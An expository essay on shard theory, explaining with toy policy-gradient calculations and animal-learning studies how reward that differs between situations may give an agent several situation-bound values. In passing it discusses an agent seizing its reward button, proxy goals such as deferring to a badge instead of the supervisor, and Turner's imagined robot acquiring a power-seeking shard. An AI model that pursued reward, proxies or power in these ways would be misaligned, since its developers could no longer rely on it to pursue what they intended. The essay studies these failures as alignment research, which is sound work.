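# Shard theory on the values an agent learns when rewards differ between situations

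## Reinforcement, shards and training targets

Shard theory is an account of how reinforcement produces values. Quintin Pope, Alex Turner and several collaborators set it out in 2022, mostly in essays on the web forum LessWrong. They start from the claim that a reward strengthens whatever processes were active in the learner when it arrived, and that those processes become active again mainly in similar situations. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) often want a system to behave one way in general and another way in certain cases, and they reward it accordingly. If Pope and Turner are right, such a system may learn several separate values, each active in its own kind of situation, instead of the single rule with exceptions that the developers intended.

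Suppose a dog is in the kitchen with its owner. The owner says "sit", the dog sits, and the owner gives it a piece of cheese. The dog's *policy* is the function that maps what it sees, hears and smells to what it does. In the AI systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers. The cheese is a *reward*. A *reinforcement event* is an occasion when the reward arrives and the dog's brain changes as a result. Reinforcement learning is training through many such events.

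In the seconds before the cheese came, the dog heard a word, saw a raised hand, smelled food, stood on cold tiles and lowered its hindquarters. *Credit assignment* is the step in which the brain strengthens some of the computations behind all this and leaves others as they were. The cheese alone does not determine which ones are strengthened. For a neural network, a common method is to calculate how a small change in each adjustable number would have affected the probability of the rewarded action, and then to shift all the numbers a little in the direction that makes that action more likely. If the owner later says "sit" in the park, where nobody has ever rewarded the dog for sitting, whether it sits depends on *generalisation*, which is how behaviour learned in training situations carries over to other situations.

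### Three essays from 2022

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay that LessWrong's *Shard Theory* index page dates to 25 July 2022, Turner argued that a trained agent does not necessarily want reward, even though textbooks commonly describe a reinforcement learner's task as getting as much reward as possible. He imagined a person who trains a machine to tidy up by pressing a reward button each time it drops trash into a can. Each press strengthens the computations the network is running at that moment, which process information about trash and cans. Turner thought that if the machine later worked out that the button delivers reward, it would not seize the button, at least not for the sake of the reward. Training had never strengthened any computation that aimed at reward, so knowing what the button does would give the machine no reason to press it.

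One objection is that training favours policies that collect a lot of reward, so it must favour policies that aim at reward. Turner answered that training just as strongly favours anything that reliably accompanies reward. If an agent gets its reward for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selection for reward is also selection for reaching red objects. This seems right for narrow training, but Turner granted that it is less convincing for broad training. When an agent learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, reward is one of the few things the tasks share. In 2025 he also conceded that a language model may already represent reward when reinforcement learning begins, because it has learned from an enormous body of text. The training could then strengthen computations about reward from the start.

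David Udell, a member of "Team Shard", a group in the research-training programme SERI MATS, published the second essay, *Shard Theory: An Overview*, on 11 August 2022. Udell (2022) turned Turner's point into a research question by asking which values a learner acquires under a given reinforcement schedule. He defined a schedule, which developers choose, as a pairing of states of the world with reinforcement events. He wrote that the attempt was "probably not going to pan out". He also thought the competing answers had little support. These included the claims that a learner adopts a single arbitrary proxy (some feature that happened to accompany reward in training) and that it always pursues reward itself.

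Pope and Turner's *The shard theory of human values* followed on 4 September. It is part of *Shard Theory*, a sequence by Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) that also includes Turner's July essay. It contains the example used in most later discussions.

### A baby and a pouch of juice

Pope and Turner begin with three assumptions about the brain. First, the cortex, which does most of the learning, starts out close to random. Second, it learns to predict its own sensory input, which machine-learning researchers call self-supervised learning and which needs no reward. Third, it also learns by reinforcement, and simpler, older circuits supply the reward.

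A newborn therefore has some reflexes and a circuit that responds to sugar on the tongue, but nothing that recognises juice. At some point juice reaches its mouth, by luck or because a parent holds the pouch. The sugar circuit releases reward, and credit assignment strengthens computations that were active shortly before. One of them may have responded to the sight of the pouch and moved a hand towards it. That computation is then slightly more likely to fire the next time the baby sees a pouch. The baby has learned to grab a pouch in front of it, a behaviour not much more elaborate than a reflex.

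Other computations then become linked to this one. In Udell's example, a baby cries, an adult brings a lollipop closer, and the sight of the bright red disk sets off the reaching movement that earlier rewards had strengthened. When the sugar arrives, credit assignment strengthens the crying along with the reaching. It could strengthen turning the head or crawling towards a juice pouch in the same way. On Udell's account, credit assignment in the brain is crude and will also strengthen random twitches that happened to occur at the right time. But twitches do not reliably lead to sugar, so later events do not strengthen them further and they remain tics at most.

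Meanwhile the child is learning to predict its surroundings and comes to represent juice as an object that can be in a refrigerator, out of sight. The computations that earlier responded to a coloured shape can now respond to this representation. Eventually the child can also plan, comparing courses of action before taking one. Pope and Turner use the metaphor of *bidding* to describe how the computations affect planning. When the juice-related computations are active, they influence the planner in ways that previously made it more likely to settle on plans that ended in juice. For instance, they might bring a memory of drinking juice to the child's attention, if that has worked before. Other sets of computations bid at the same time, so a child with one set that favours juice and another that favours playing with adults may start towards an adult, see a juice pouch and change course.

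The word "bid" suggests a more elaborate mechanism than the theory describes. Pope and Turner give no rule for how strong a bid is or how the planner combines several bids. The computations that bid need not search for plans themselves and only have to push in directions that reward has strengthened.

### What the terms mean

A *shard*, in Pope and Turner's definition, is a set of contextually activated computations that influence decisions and result from similar reinforcement events. The juice-shard consists of the computations that steer the child towards juice and that formed because drinking juice was rewarding. A *subshard* is a component of a shard that itself becomes active in particular contexts, such as the rule for grabbing a pouch in plain view. Udell uses "shard" more loosely, for any contextually activated computation that steers behaviour, whatever its reinforcement history,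 and he describes the typical shard as a chain of many subshards. Neither definition includes a test for finding shards in a network.

In shard theory, a *value* is any contextual influence on decision-making, whether or not the agent endorses it. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile is rewarding, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the thought of telling a joke. The result is a "friendship-shard" that inclines a person to spend time with the friend when the friend is nearby. A smoker's craving after dinner also counts as a value. This is broader than the ordinary sense of the word, as Pope acknowledged in a 2023 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI alignment research. He said that the things people call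 values differ from their other habits of planning largely because the person and those around them endorse them. Most people want to go on being good, for example, but few would mind a pill that made them better at one programming language than at another.

*Context* means the inputs that reach a given computation, including the agent's own internal state, rather than the agent's location. If hunger is among the inputs to the juice-shard, a hungry child and a full one sitting in the same chair before the same pouch are in different contexts for that shard. A circuit that responds only to the sight of a pouch is in the same context whether the child sees the pouch in the kitchen or on a train. Udell points out that a shard can be sensitive only to features that the network represents somewhere. If the network represents two situations identically, no shard in it can be active in one and inactive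 in the other.

In Udell's account, a shard is at minimum a circuit that detects a certain input and produces a fixed sequence of behaviour, without planning. Most shards do not argue as people do, but he allows that large shards in a capable network can become intelligent, and he models those as negotiating with one another. His example is a person who turns down a prestigious law school for fear that life there would feed an egotistical streak. Udell attributes the refusal to the person's other shards, which keep the egotistical one away from the rewards that would strengthen it. A wiki entry on the theory by Udell and the forum user Noosphere89 also treats negotiation as something that sophisticated shards may do. Even without negotiation, circuits as simple as the pouch-grabbing rule would be enough to bind values to situations.

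### From babies to trained networks

The name "shard theory" covers two claims. The first is that human values grew out of simple reward circuits and a lifetime of reinforcement. The second is that reinforcement has the same kind of effect on artificial networks. Pope thinks the two claims belong together. He told AXRP that the main driver of human learning is basically error minimisation together with reward signals. He also said that brains and language models learn in similar ways. Both acquire most of their abilities by predicting input (sights and sounds for brains, text for language models), and a comparatively small amount of reinforcement then directs those abilities.

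Pope also had a practical reason for studying people. Nobody can write down everything that human values contain, so he would rather reproduce the process that creates them. He compared this to copying a painting by having someone paint it again. A photograph would match the colours more exactly but miss the texture of the brushwork, which might turn out to matter. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objected that a camera at least gives fine control over whatever one can measure. Pope agreed that the analogy fails there, but replied that alignment researchers have no equivalent of a camera, because no method other than deep learning has come close to producing capable systems.

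Shard theory's account of people could be true without its account of neural networks, and vice versa. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in October 2022 that many human values are highly heritable, which contradicts the theory's picture of a mind that learns its values almost from nothing. His argument is not decisive, because the genome need not specify a heritable trait in advance (mathematical ability also runs in families). If it succeeds, it damages the account of people and makes Pope's comparison less persuasive, but neural networks have no genome, and their developers choose the rewards. The account of neural networks also has gaps. Udell was more confident in his predictions about agents trained by reinforcement than in those about language models that learn only from a fixed body of text. Today's language models usually train on text first and then by reinforcement, so they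 begin reinforcement with many concepts that a newborn lacks.

The second claim matters most to people who train AI systems, because it bears on what they are trying to train. An *alignment target* is the behaviour or motivation that developers try to instil in a system. Seth Herd's *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* gives the example of a developer who sincerely says that an AI will be safe because it will do what people tell it to do. Herd adds that current practice is more mixed. Developers train models to predict text, follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems, and following instructions conflicts with refusing harmful requests whenever someone asks for something harmful.

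One way to reconcile them is a *target with exceptions*, which states a general rule and the situations in which it gives way. The standard example is "Follow instructions except when they cause harm." OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a much more elaborate version, in which every instruction and policy has a level of authority and the higher level prevails in a conflict. A model should help a user write a business plan for a tobacco company without first lecturing them on ethics. It should not help a user build a bomb, because the rule against that is one of the few that neither users nor developers can override. Exceptions can also allow a model to comply with a request that a policy would otherwise rule out. OpenAI has a default policy against abusive language, but a user who asks for a roast should generally get one.

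A person who reads such a document learns the rule and its exceptions together, whereas a network is rewarded case by case, perhaps for a useful business plan in one case and a refusal in another. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Herd expects the goals produced by mixed training to compete for control of the system, and he finds the outcome hard to predict. Shard theory makes a more definite prediction, which is the claim under examination. It holds that a neural network that receives different rewards in different situations will acquire several values, each active mainly in situations like those in which reward strengthened it, instead of one goal that it pursues everywhere.

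## From reinforcement to situation-bound values

The argument behind this prediction has four steps. Pope and Turner do not number them, but they rely on all of them.

1. A reward changes the computations that produced the rewarded act.
2. Those computations fire only on certain inputs.
3. They are therefore strongest in situations like the ones in which the reward came.
4. Different rewards in different situations therefore build different values.

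For a neural network, we can check these steps against the formula for the training algorithm, whereas a dog owner would probably accept them as common sense. This check shows that the first step needs some correction and that the third holds only to a degree that depends on the network.

### What a reward changes

The common way to assign credit in a neural network, as in the previous section, is with a *policy-gradient* method, such as REINFORCE, a simple early version, or PPO, which limits how far a single update can move the policy. In September 2023 Turner added a note to *Reward is not the optimization target* to say that the essay addresses policy-gradient methods.

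Let $x$ be a situation, $a$ the action the agent takes in it, and $\theta$ the network's adjustable numbers. The policy takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$. In the simplest version, one update is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,A(x,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid x).$$

The last factor is a gradient. It has one entry for each adjustable number, giving the rate at which the log-probability of the action rises as that number increases. (The logarithm simplifies the algebra, and it rises whenever the probability does.) The step size $\alpha$ is a small positive constant. The *advantage* $A(x,a)$ is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that situation. The update makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive, makes it less likely if the advantage is negative, and changes nothing if the advantage is zero. A dog that learned this way,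 and that always sat and always got the same amount of cheese for it, would therefore learn nothing from the next piece.

The first version of Turner's essay described policy gradients as reinforcing the computations that came before the reward. On 15 November 2022 he added that this "is not true in general" and changed the text. The essay now describes reward as making certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations.

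His note does not explain the failure, but a very simple network shows one way it can happen. Suppose the dog can only sit or not sit, and the last stage of its network adds up signals from many internal circuits. Circuit $i$ sends a signal $h_i(x)$, which is zero or positive, and the network multiplies it by a weight $v_i$. The larger the total, the larger the probability $p$ that the dog sits (through the standard logistic function, which turns any total into a number between 0 and 1). If the dog sits, each weight changes by

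$$\Delta v_i = \alpha\,A\,(1-p)\,h_i(x).$$

A circuit's old weight affects this change only through $p$, which is the same for every circuit. Suppose one circuit was active because the tiles were cold, but it had no influence on the sitting. The reward gives it a positive weight, so it will make sitting more likely the next time it is active. Another active circuit had a negative weight, which made sitting less likely. The reward makes that weight less negative, so this circuit's influence weakens even though it was active. Inactive circuits keep their weights.

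So a reward makes the act more likely on the inputs that were present, partly by strengthening the circuits that produced it and partly by recruiting circuits that didn't. This claim is looser than the first step of the argument stated above, but the rest of the argument probably still works because the claim still refers to the inputs.

Turner accepts that training will also strengthen some unrelated rules. His essay *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes a hypothetical robot that developers train to want diamonds by rewarding it when it approaches one. If a trainer accidentally gives the reward at the wrong moment, it may slightly strengthen a rule such as turning around near a wall. Turner thinks this does little harm as long as it is rare. He also suggests placing a label that reads "diamond" under the stone to make the robot's internal representation of diamonds more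 active, because he expects strongly active features to affect the update more. In the simple network above, the factor $h_i(x)$ has this effect.

The second step of the argument is that computations fire only on certain inputs. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner describes a person eating pizza with friends and lists the thoughts that a rewarding bite might strengthen. Most are conditional rules, such as raising the slice to the mouth if the pizza is in front of the person, belongs to them and they are hungry. A bystander can't see ownership or hunger, which fits shard theory's broad sense of "context". Udell and Noosphere89 likewise write that a reinforced shard is more likely to trigger again on "similar cognitive inputs".

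In a network, a rule usually fires by degrees. Turner describes the robot's rule as a continuous influence, so the more strongly the network registers a nearby diamond, the more it favours approaching. Networks also contain some computations that have no condition. For example, many networks add a fixed number, called a bias, to a total whatever the input is. If training stores part of a lesson in a bias that favours sitting, that part applies in the kitchen, in the park and everywhere else. Shard theory defines shards as contextually activated, so the second step is true of shards by definition. Only experiments can settle how much of a network's behaviour comes from shards in this sense and how much comes from computations that always run.

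### How far a lesson spreads

The third step ties a value to a situation, and it depends on what makes two situations similar. Turner writes that credit assignment makes the decisions that led to the pizza more likely "in similar situations in the future". But a kitchen and a park differ in almost everything a person would notice, while a dog may hear "sit" in both, so it isn't obvious whether they count as similar.

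The update formula contains its own measure of similarity. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in situation $x$, and the update moves its adjustable numbers by $\Delta\theta$. The same numbers determine what the agent does in every other situation, so its behaviour there can change too. For a small step, the log-probability of an action $a'$ in another situation $x'$ changes by roughly the inner product of $\Delta\theta$ with the gradient of that log-probability. (To take an inner product, multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the results.) Substituting the update for $\Delta\theta$ gives

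$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid x') \approx \alpha\,A(x,a)\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid x'),\; \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\big\rangle.$$

The inner product measures how much rewarding an action in $x$ changes the agent's tendency to take it in $x'$. It is large and positive when the same adjustable numbers favour the action in both situations. It is zero when the two situations depend on different numbers, so the reward in $x$ does not change behaviour in $x'$. If it is negative, a reward for sitting in the kitchen makes the dog less likely to sit in the park.

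In the simple dog network, if only the final weights can change, the inner product for sitting in the two places is

$$(1-p)(1-p')\sum_i h_i(x)\,h_i(x'),$$

where $p'$ is the probability of sitting in the park. The sum is large when the same circuits are active in both places. If the network registers the spoken word and very little else, the kitchen and the park are almost the same situation to it, and a lesson from one transfers almost whole to the other. If most of the active circuits respond to tiles, walls and the smell of food, little transfers. The third step of the argument therefore holds only as far as the network represents the situations differently.

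A single reward can change behavior more in another situation than in the one where it was given. Suppose the dog already sits nearly every time in the kitchen but only sometimes in the park, and similar circuits are active in both. The factor $1-p$ for the kitchen is then close to zero, which makes the whole update small, but the change in the probability of sitting contains that factor twice for the kitchen and only once for the park. One more piece of cheese in the kitchen can therefore raise the probability of sitting more in the park than in the kitchen. The dog still sits most reliably in the kitchen, so the third step holds as a claim about the combined effect of many rewards, but not about each reward separately.

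As long as the gradients change little, the effects of many small updates roughly add up. An agent's tendency to do something in a new situation is then its initial tendency plus a contribution from every past reinforcement event. Each contribution depends on the advantage at the time and on the inner product between the old situation and the new one. This is about the closest mathematical counterpart to the informal claim that a value is strongest in situations that resemble those where the agent was rewarded.

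The gradients do change in practice. Researchers call the full table of inner products between situations the *neural tangent kernel*. In a footnote to *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, which he also quotes in the July essay, Turner notes that this kernel seems to adapt to the task during training, so that a network learns faster in directions similar to those it has already learned. In his example, someone who already runs away from wolves can learn from one frightening encounter with a bear to run from large furry animals in general, because the person already has the needed concepts. A learner without those concepts might learn to fear only that bear in that clearing.

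According to CHAI's notice, reward "upweights and generalizes" the thoughts that led to it. Turner's story about the robot relies on the generalizing as much as on the upweighting. His robot wins games of simulated chess, solves mazes and walks across rooms, and each task ends with a diamond and a reward. Because diamonds are present at every reward, training strengthens the circuits that respond to diamonds more than it strengthens the circuits for chess or mazes. Turner expects training to widen the range of inputs that activate the diamond circuits until the robot wants diamonds in most situations. The process that ties a value to the kitchen can therefore also extend it to other situations, if the rewards come in enough different places.

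Pope and Turner say it is plain that shards are most active in situations like those in which reward strengthened them. They mention theoretical arguments for this in a footnote but leave them out, so readers can't assess them. The formula supports a weaker claim, because what counts as similar for the network may not count as similar for a person. Turner was more careful in July, when he warned of the "potential treacheries of anglicizing imaginary gradient updates" and gave as his example the phrase about being more likely to eat pizza in similar situations.

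### Altruism and obedience

Pope and Turner also support the third step with evidence about people. Udell's *Shard Theory* presents the theory as a source of predictions about both trained models and humans, so facts about human behaviour should count for or against it.

Pope and Turner take one case from the philosopher Peter Singer, in which someone walking past a pond sees a small child drowning and can save the child but would ruin an expensive pair of shoes. They expect that most people would do it, although few give the same amount of money to save a child far away. They attribute the difference to past rewards. When a person made children happy or kept them safe, the child was usually present, and the reward may have come from seeing the child smile. The shard that grew from these events is therefore most active when a child is in view, less active when the person only knows that the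 child exists, and weaker still at the thought that people are suffering somewhere. Past rewards also involved one child at a time, which is how Pope and Turner explain why people's willingness to pay does not rise in proportion to the number of children at risk.

The other case is Stanley Milgram's research on obedience at Yale in the early 1960s. An experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake, but the participants did not know this. In the first published version, 26 of 40 continued to the strongest shock. Pope and Turner suggest that most people learn shards for obedience and cooperation from rewards they receive around parents and teachers. A laboratory with an official procedure and an experimenter giving orders resembles those situations, so the shards are unusually active there. Milgram's variations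 on the experiment fit this fairly well. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of participants obeyed to the end. When participants had to press the victim's hand onto a metal plate, 30% obeyed to the end. One could add that a shard for compassion was more active in that version because the victim was so close.

Pope and Turner admit that they could not have predicted Milgram's rate of obedience in advance. This matters because a theory gains little support from a result if it could have explained the opposite result as easily. They knew how people behave in both cases before they wrote, and nobody had recorded the participants' histories of reward. They had to infer those histories from what parents and teachers usually do, and they could choose the parts that fit. If people had cared as much about distant children as about near ones, a shard theorist could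 have pointed to the praise children get for putting coins in a collection box.

Other explanations also cover the same facts. An evolutionary psychologist can say that humans evolved in small groups and inherited a concern for whoever is close by. Almost any theory of authority would predict that obedience weakens when the authority leaves the room. The two cases show that the third step is compatible with some well-known behaviour, but they hardly favour it over its rivals. In a better test, researchers would fix the history of reward first, write down what the theory predicts in a new situation, and only then observe the behaviour. Such a test is very difficult to run with people but fairly easy with a neural network.

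Geoffrey Miller presents evidence that human values are heritable, including an estimate of about 40% for political values. This further weakens the human cases, because people could inherit a tendency to help those nearby rather than learn it through rewards.

### Which circuits a gradient strengthens

A comment under *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* raises a more technical objection. Turner's story requires lessons to spread between similar situations, but it also requires a shard that already works to keep growing, from a reflex that moves the robot towards a visible diamond to an ability to plan how to get diamonds that are out of sight. In Turner's phrase, the established diamond concept "gradient starves" its rivals. Because it already earns the reward, the updates do little to build anything in its place.

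The commenter doubted that gradients favour established shards in this way. Each step strengthens every input to a neuron that would have contributed to the desired result, whether or not that input belongs to an established shard. The commenter thought very large networks generalise well because they promote all the relevant hypotheses at once. Larger networks also move a smaller distance with each update, within a region where their behaviour changes almost linearly, so what they learn early should have less influence on what they learn later. The commenter was not certain of this, since developers usually train larger networks on more data, which might restore that influence.

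The simple dog network supports both sides to some extent. Its final weights behave as the commenter described, since every active circuit gains weight in proportion to its activity. But training also changes the numbers inside each circuit. If $u_i$ is one of the numbers inside circuit $i$, it changes by

$$\Delta u_i = \alpha\,A\,(1-p)\,v_i\,\frac{\partial h_i(x)}{\partial u_i}.$$

Here the circuit's weight $v_i$ does matter, because a circuit with a large weight undergoes large internal changes, while one with a weight of zero undergoes none until it gains some weight. So a circuit that already has influence develops faster, all else equal. The commenter suggested a similar alternative reading of Turner's story, in which successful shards take over parts of unsuccessful ones early in training and then learn faster because more of the network feeds into them.

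The factor $1-p$ also gives some support to starvation. Once the established circuits make the rewarded action nearly certain, this factor is close to zero and every update is small, including those that would have strengthened a competing circuit. The advantage also shrinks, because a reward that the agent gets every time is no better than the agent's average reward. But this kind of starvation preserves whatever combination of circuits produces the action, so if the early updates strengthened a diamond circuit and a circuit for shiny objects equally, both survive.

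Turner's reply addressed other parts of the comment but did not say why gradients would favour established shards. The commenter had called it too good to be true that the quirks of gradient descent should be exactly what alignment needs. Turner replied that seeming too good to be true is no reason for something not to work. He also objected to the suggestion that one could criticise a reward scheme by finding its errors and describing a policy that exploits them. He said that reinforcement learning does not search intelligently for such policies, and that which rewards an agent exploits depends on what it tries.

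That last remark suggests a partial answer to the objection about size, and the essay already contains the main step. An agent that learns from its own actions also determines what it will learn from next. A robot that has begun to approach diamonds spends more time near them, collects more of its rewards there and has fewer chances to learn anything else. Early learning can therefore influence later learning through the robot's experience, even in a network so large that the gradients alone would not reflect it. This answer does not apply to a system that learns from a fixed set of examples, and it does not explain how the network divides credit among several circuits that are active together near the diamond.

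The objection weakens the third step of the four-step argument the least. If every active circuit gains some influence, behaviour still transfers most to situations in which the same circuits are active. The objection does more to weaken the idea of a few distinct shards, each with its own concern. Such a network may contain thousands of slight, overlapping tendencies, and any boundary between one value and another may be arbitrary.

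### Different rewards in different situations

The fourth step is that different rewards in different situations build different values. Much of this follows from how shard theory uses the word "value". Suppose an owner rewards a dog for fetching in the park and for lying still in the kitchen, and the dog's brain uses mostly different circuits in the two places. The two lessons then interfere little with each other, and each leaves computations that influence the dog's decisions in the place where it was taught. In shard theory, this is enough for the dog to have two values. Under a stricter definition, where the dog must want something and pursue it by various means, it would take more evidence to show that the dog has two values.

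In Turner's story, a robot acquires several values even though its developers reward it only for being near diamonds. Besides a diamond shard, it ends up with a shard for power, active in most situations, a shard for games, active when a video game is nearby, and weaker shards for reward and for human approval. The approval shard is active mainly around people in settings like those of the robot's early training. Even the diamond shard has parts with their own contexts, and the part that concerns looking at diamonds is active only when some are close. Turner has these shards later settle on a common set of priorities, which is a separate claim. He invented the list of shards, and he says that many details of the story will turn out to be wrong. But the theory implies that the number of values an agent learns need not match the number of things its developers reward. The features of the situation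 that are present whenever reward arrives seem to matter more.

Different rewards can also help the network separate situations that it at first treats as alike. In Turner's example, the developers reward the robot for approaching a diamond and penalise it for approaching a sapphire, a group of five chairs, a shiny white object or some other small object. Diamonds and sapphires activate many of the same circuits, so at first the penalty for approaching a sapphire also makes the robot less likely to approach a diamond. The reward strengthens the circuits that respond to diamonds, but the penalty weakens any of them that also respond to sapphires. After enough examples, a circuit that responds only to diamonds largely determines whether the robot approaches. The robot can learn this distinction because it already has a concept of diamonds from earlier training on images and text.

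## Consistent, conditional and inconsistent reward

Turner's robot can learn to approach diamonds and avoid sapphires because it can tell them apart. If both stones looked the same on its camera, the same rewards and penalties would lead it to learn something quite different. "Reward that differs between situations" therefore covers several cases, and shard theory does not imply the same result for all of them.

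An agent might receive instructions about travel bookings and medicines, and either defer to them or refuse. Under *consistent reward*, which treats a behaviour the same way in every training situation, the developers reward deferring on both topics. If both topics activate some of the same circuits, the agent should learn a broad tendency to defer, even on topics it never saw in training.

*Conditional reward* depends on a feature of the situation that the agent can perceive. Here the developers reward the agent for deferring about bookings and for refusing about medicines. Shard theory predicts that the agent will learn separate values, because reward can strengthen circuits that respond to bookings by deferring and other circuits that respond to medicines by refusing.

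Reward is *inconsistent* when it varies between situations that the agent cannot tell apart. For example, one rater might reward deferring and another might reward refusing, when nothing in an instruction reveals who will rate the answer. No circuit in the agent responds to the difference, so the agent cannot learn a separate value for each rater. It should instead learn a single tendency that depends on both raters' rewards.

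Uniform reward is easy to confuse with these cases when the thing rewarded always appears beside a *proxy*. Suppose the developers reward the agent every time it defers to its supervisor, and in training the supervisor always wears a badge. The agent may learn to defer to the supervisor, to the badge, or partly to each. If it later obeys a stranger who wears a badge and ignores the supervisor without one, an observer might wrongly think that the developers had rewarded it differently in different situations. A real example is a network that learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese always lay towards the top right corner.

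### Two lessons about deferring

A small calculation shows how these cases come apart. Call bookings situation A and medicines situation B, and let C be a new topic. The agent's tendency to defer is a *logit*, a number that the logistic function turns into a probability (a logit of 0 means 50%). The logit is the sum of a weight $w_s$ that all situations share and a weight that belongs to one situation:

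$$z_A = w_s + w_A,\qquad z_B = w_s + w_B,\qquad z_C = w_s.$$

All weights start at 0, and the step size and the advantage are both 1. If $p$ is the current probability of deferring, the policy-gradient formula adds $1-p$ to each active weight when the agent earns a reward for deferring, and subtracts $p$ from each active weight when the agent earns a reward for refusing.

The agent gets its first reward for deferring in A. Its probability of deferring there was 50%, so $w_s$ and $w_A$ both rise to 0.5. The agent now defers 73% of the time in A, and 62% of the time in B and C, where it has had no reward yet.

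Under consistent reward, the agent's second reward is for deferring in B. The probability of deferring there is 0.62, so $w_s$ and $w_B$ each rise by 0.38. The shared weight is then 0.88, and the agent defers in C with probability 0.71.

Under conditional reward, the agent gets its second reward for refusing in B. The shared weight $w_s$ and the weight $w_B$ each fall by 0.62. This leaves $w_s$ at −0.12, so the agent has a 47% chance of deferring in C.

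If the agent cannot tell A from B, the situation-specific weights have no effect. The same two rewards, one for deferring and one for refusing, change only the shared weight, which again ends at −0.12.

| Reward for | Deferring in A | Deferring in B | Deferring in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferring in A, then deferring in B (consistent) | 80% | 78% | 71% |
| Deferring in A, then refusing in B (conditional) | 59% | 32% | 47% |
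| Deferring, then refusing, with A and B indistinguishable (inconsistent) | 47% | 47% | 47% |

Conditional and inconsistent reward give the same figure for C and differ only in A and B, so a test on a new topic alone could not distinguish them. In the conditional case, the lesson about refusing in B also lowers deferring in A from 73% to 59%, although nobody penalised deferring there. The figure for C falls below 50% only because the lesson about refusing came second. If the order is reversed, C ends at 53%.

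More training increases the contrast. Every update changes the shared weight and one specific weight by the same amount, so $w_s$ always equals the sum of all the specific weights. If the developers reward deferring in $n$ situations, the logit in a new situation is $n/(n+1)$ of the average logit in the trained ones, which is two thirds for two situations and ten elevenths for ten. If they reward opposite acts in A and B equally often, the two specific weights roughly cancel, so the shared weight stays near zero and the agent has hardly any tendency either way in a new situation.

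Long training under inconsistent reward, however, leads the agent to favour whichever behaviour is rewarded more often. If the rater who rewards deferring handles 70% of the instructions and the rater who rewards not deferring handles the rest, an agent that samples its own answers receives an average push towards deferring proportional to $p(1-p)(0.7-0.3)$, where $p$ is its probability of deferring. This push is always positive, so the agent ends up deferring nearly every time, including in the 30% of cases where deferring earns nothing. If each rater handles half the instructions, the average push is zero and the agent drifts by chance.

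The same scheme can include the badge, with one weight for the supervisor and another for the badge. If the agent is rewarded twice for deferring when both are present, the two weights receive identical updates and end at 0.77 each. The agent then defers 82% of the time when both are present and 68% of the time when only one is.

This linear model, trained for two steps, illustrates the idea but doesn't prove it. Its features were chosen in advance and each has a single weight, whereas a real network develops its own features and can combine them. A network might learn a weight for "medicines and a request for a dose", or come to represent A and B so differently that the two representations share almost nothing.

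### How far animals carry a lesson

Psychologists had studied how the effects of rewards spread between situations for decades before shard theory. In 1956 Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish published an experiment in which pigeons earned food by pecking a key lit with a single colour, such as a yellowish green (550 nanometres). The experimenters then stopped the food and showed the birds other colours in random order. The birds pecked fastest at the training colour and more slowly the further a colour was from it. Psychologists call this decline a *generalisation gradient*.

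*Searching for nothing*, a paper on how animals judge time, describes a similar gradient for sound. Jenkins and Harrison gave pigeons food for pecking while a 1,000-hertz tone was playing, and no food when it was off. In tests, the birds pecked fast when the tone was near 1,000 hertz and more slowly when it was further from that frequency. They also trained some pigeons with the tone on the whole time, and those birds later pecked at about the same rate whatever frequency they heard.

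Both groups had earned food while the same tone played, but only the birds that had also gone without food in silence paid much attention to it. The linear model gives a similar result. When the tone is always on, the weights for the tone and for the rest of the cage grow together, so changing the tone's frequency removes only part of the tendency to peck. Periods of silence without food lower the cage's weight, so pecking comes to depend mostly on the tone. Conditional reward thus restricts a behaviour to a narrower range of the feature on which the reward depends.

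This takes time. *SSCC TD*, which presents a computer model of conditioning, recalls an experiment in which Ivan Pavlov showed a dog two luminous shapes. Food followed the circle and never the square. At first the dog salivated at both, and only after enough training did it salivate at the circle alone. The simulation in the paper goes through the same two stages. (Pavlov's dog got its food whatever it did, so it was learning what to expect more than what to do. Most of the research on fear works this way too.)

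Discrimination training can also move the strongest response away from the rewarded situation. Experimenters rewarded pigeons for pecking at lights of 540 and 580 nanometres, but not at 560. The birds then pecked fastest at wavelengths slightly below 540 and slightly above 580. In a similar experiment with lights of different brightness, all twelve pigeons showed such a shift.

The formula for how a lesson spreads can accommodate this result, because it adds up a contribution from every past event. The result nevertheless seems to contradict the third step of the shard-theory argument, which says that a value is strongest in situations like those where the reward came. Kenneth Spence had proposed a similar account in 1937. Suppose a lesson keeps its full strength in the same situation, 80% of it one step away, 50% two steps away and 25% three steps away. An animal learns to peck at one colour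 and, with equal strength, to hold back at the colour one step to the left. Its tendency to peck is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 at the rewarded colour, 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 one step to the right, and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 two steps to the right. The tendency is therefore strongest one step to the right of the rewarded colour. The third step still holds for how each lesson spreads, but the sum of several lessons can be strongest in a situation where the agent has never had a reward.

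Learning not to respond also generalizes to similar stimuli. *Generalization Gradients for Acquisition and Extinction in Human Contingency Learning* reports an experiment in which people first learned to respond to one stimulus. Five groups then learned to stop responding to a second stimulus, which was more similar to the first for some groups than for others. When the first stimulus was shown again, the response to it recovered to a different extent in each group. Learning to stop responding to the second stimulus had weakened the response to the first by an amount that depended on their similarity, much as learning to refuse in B lowered deferring in A.

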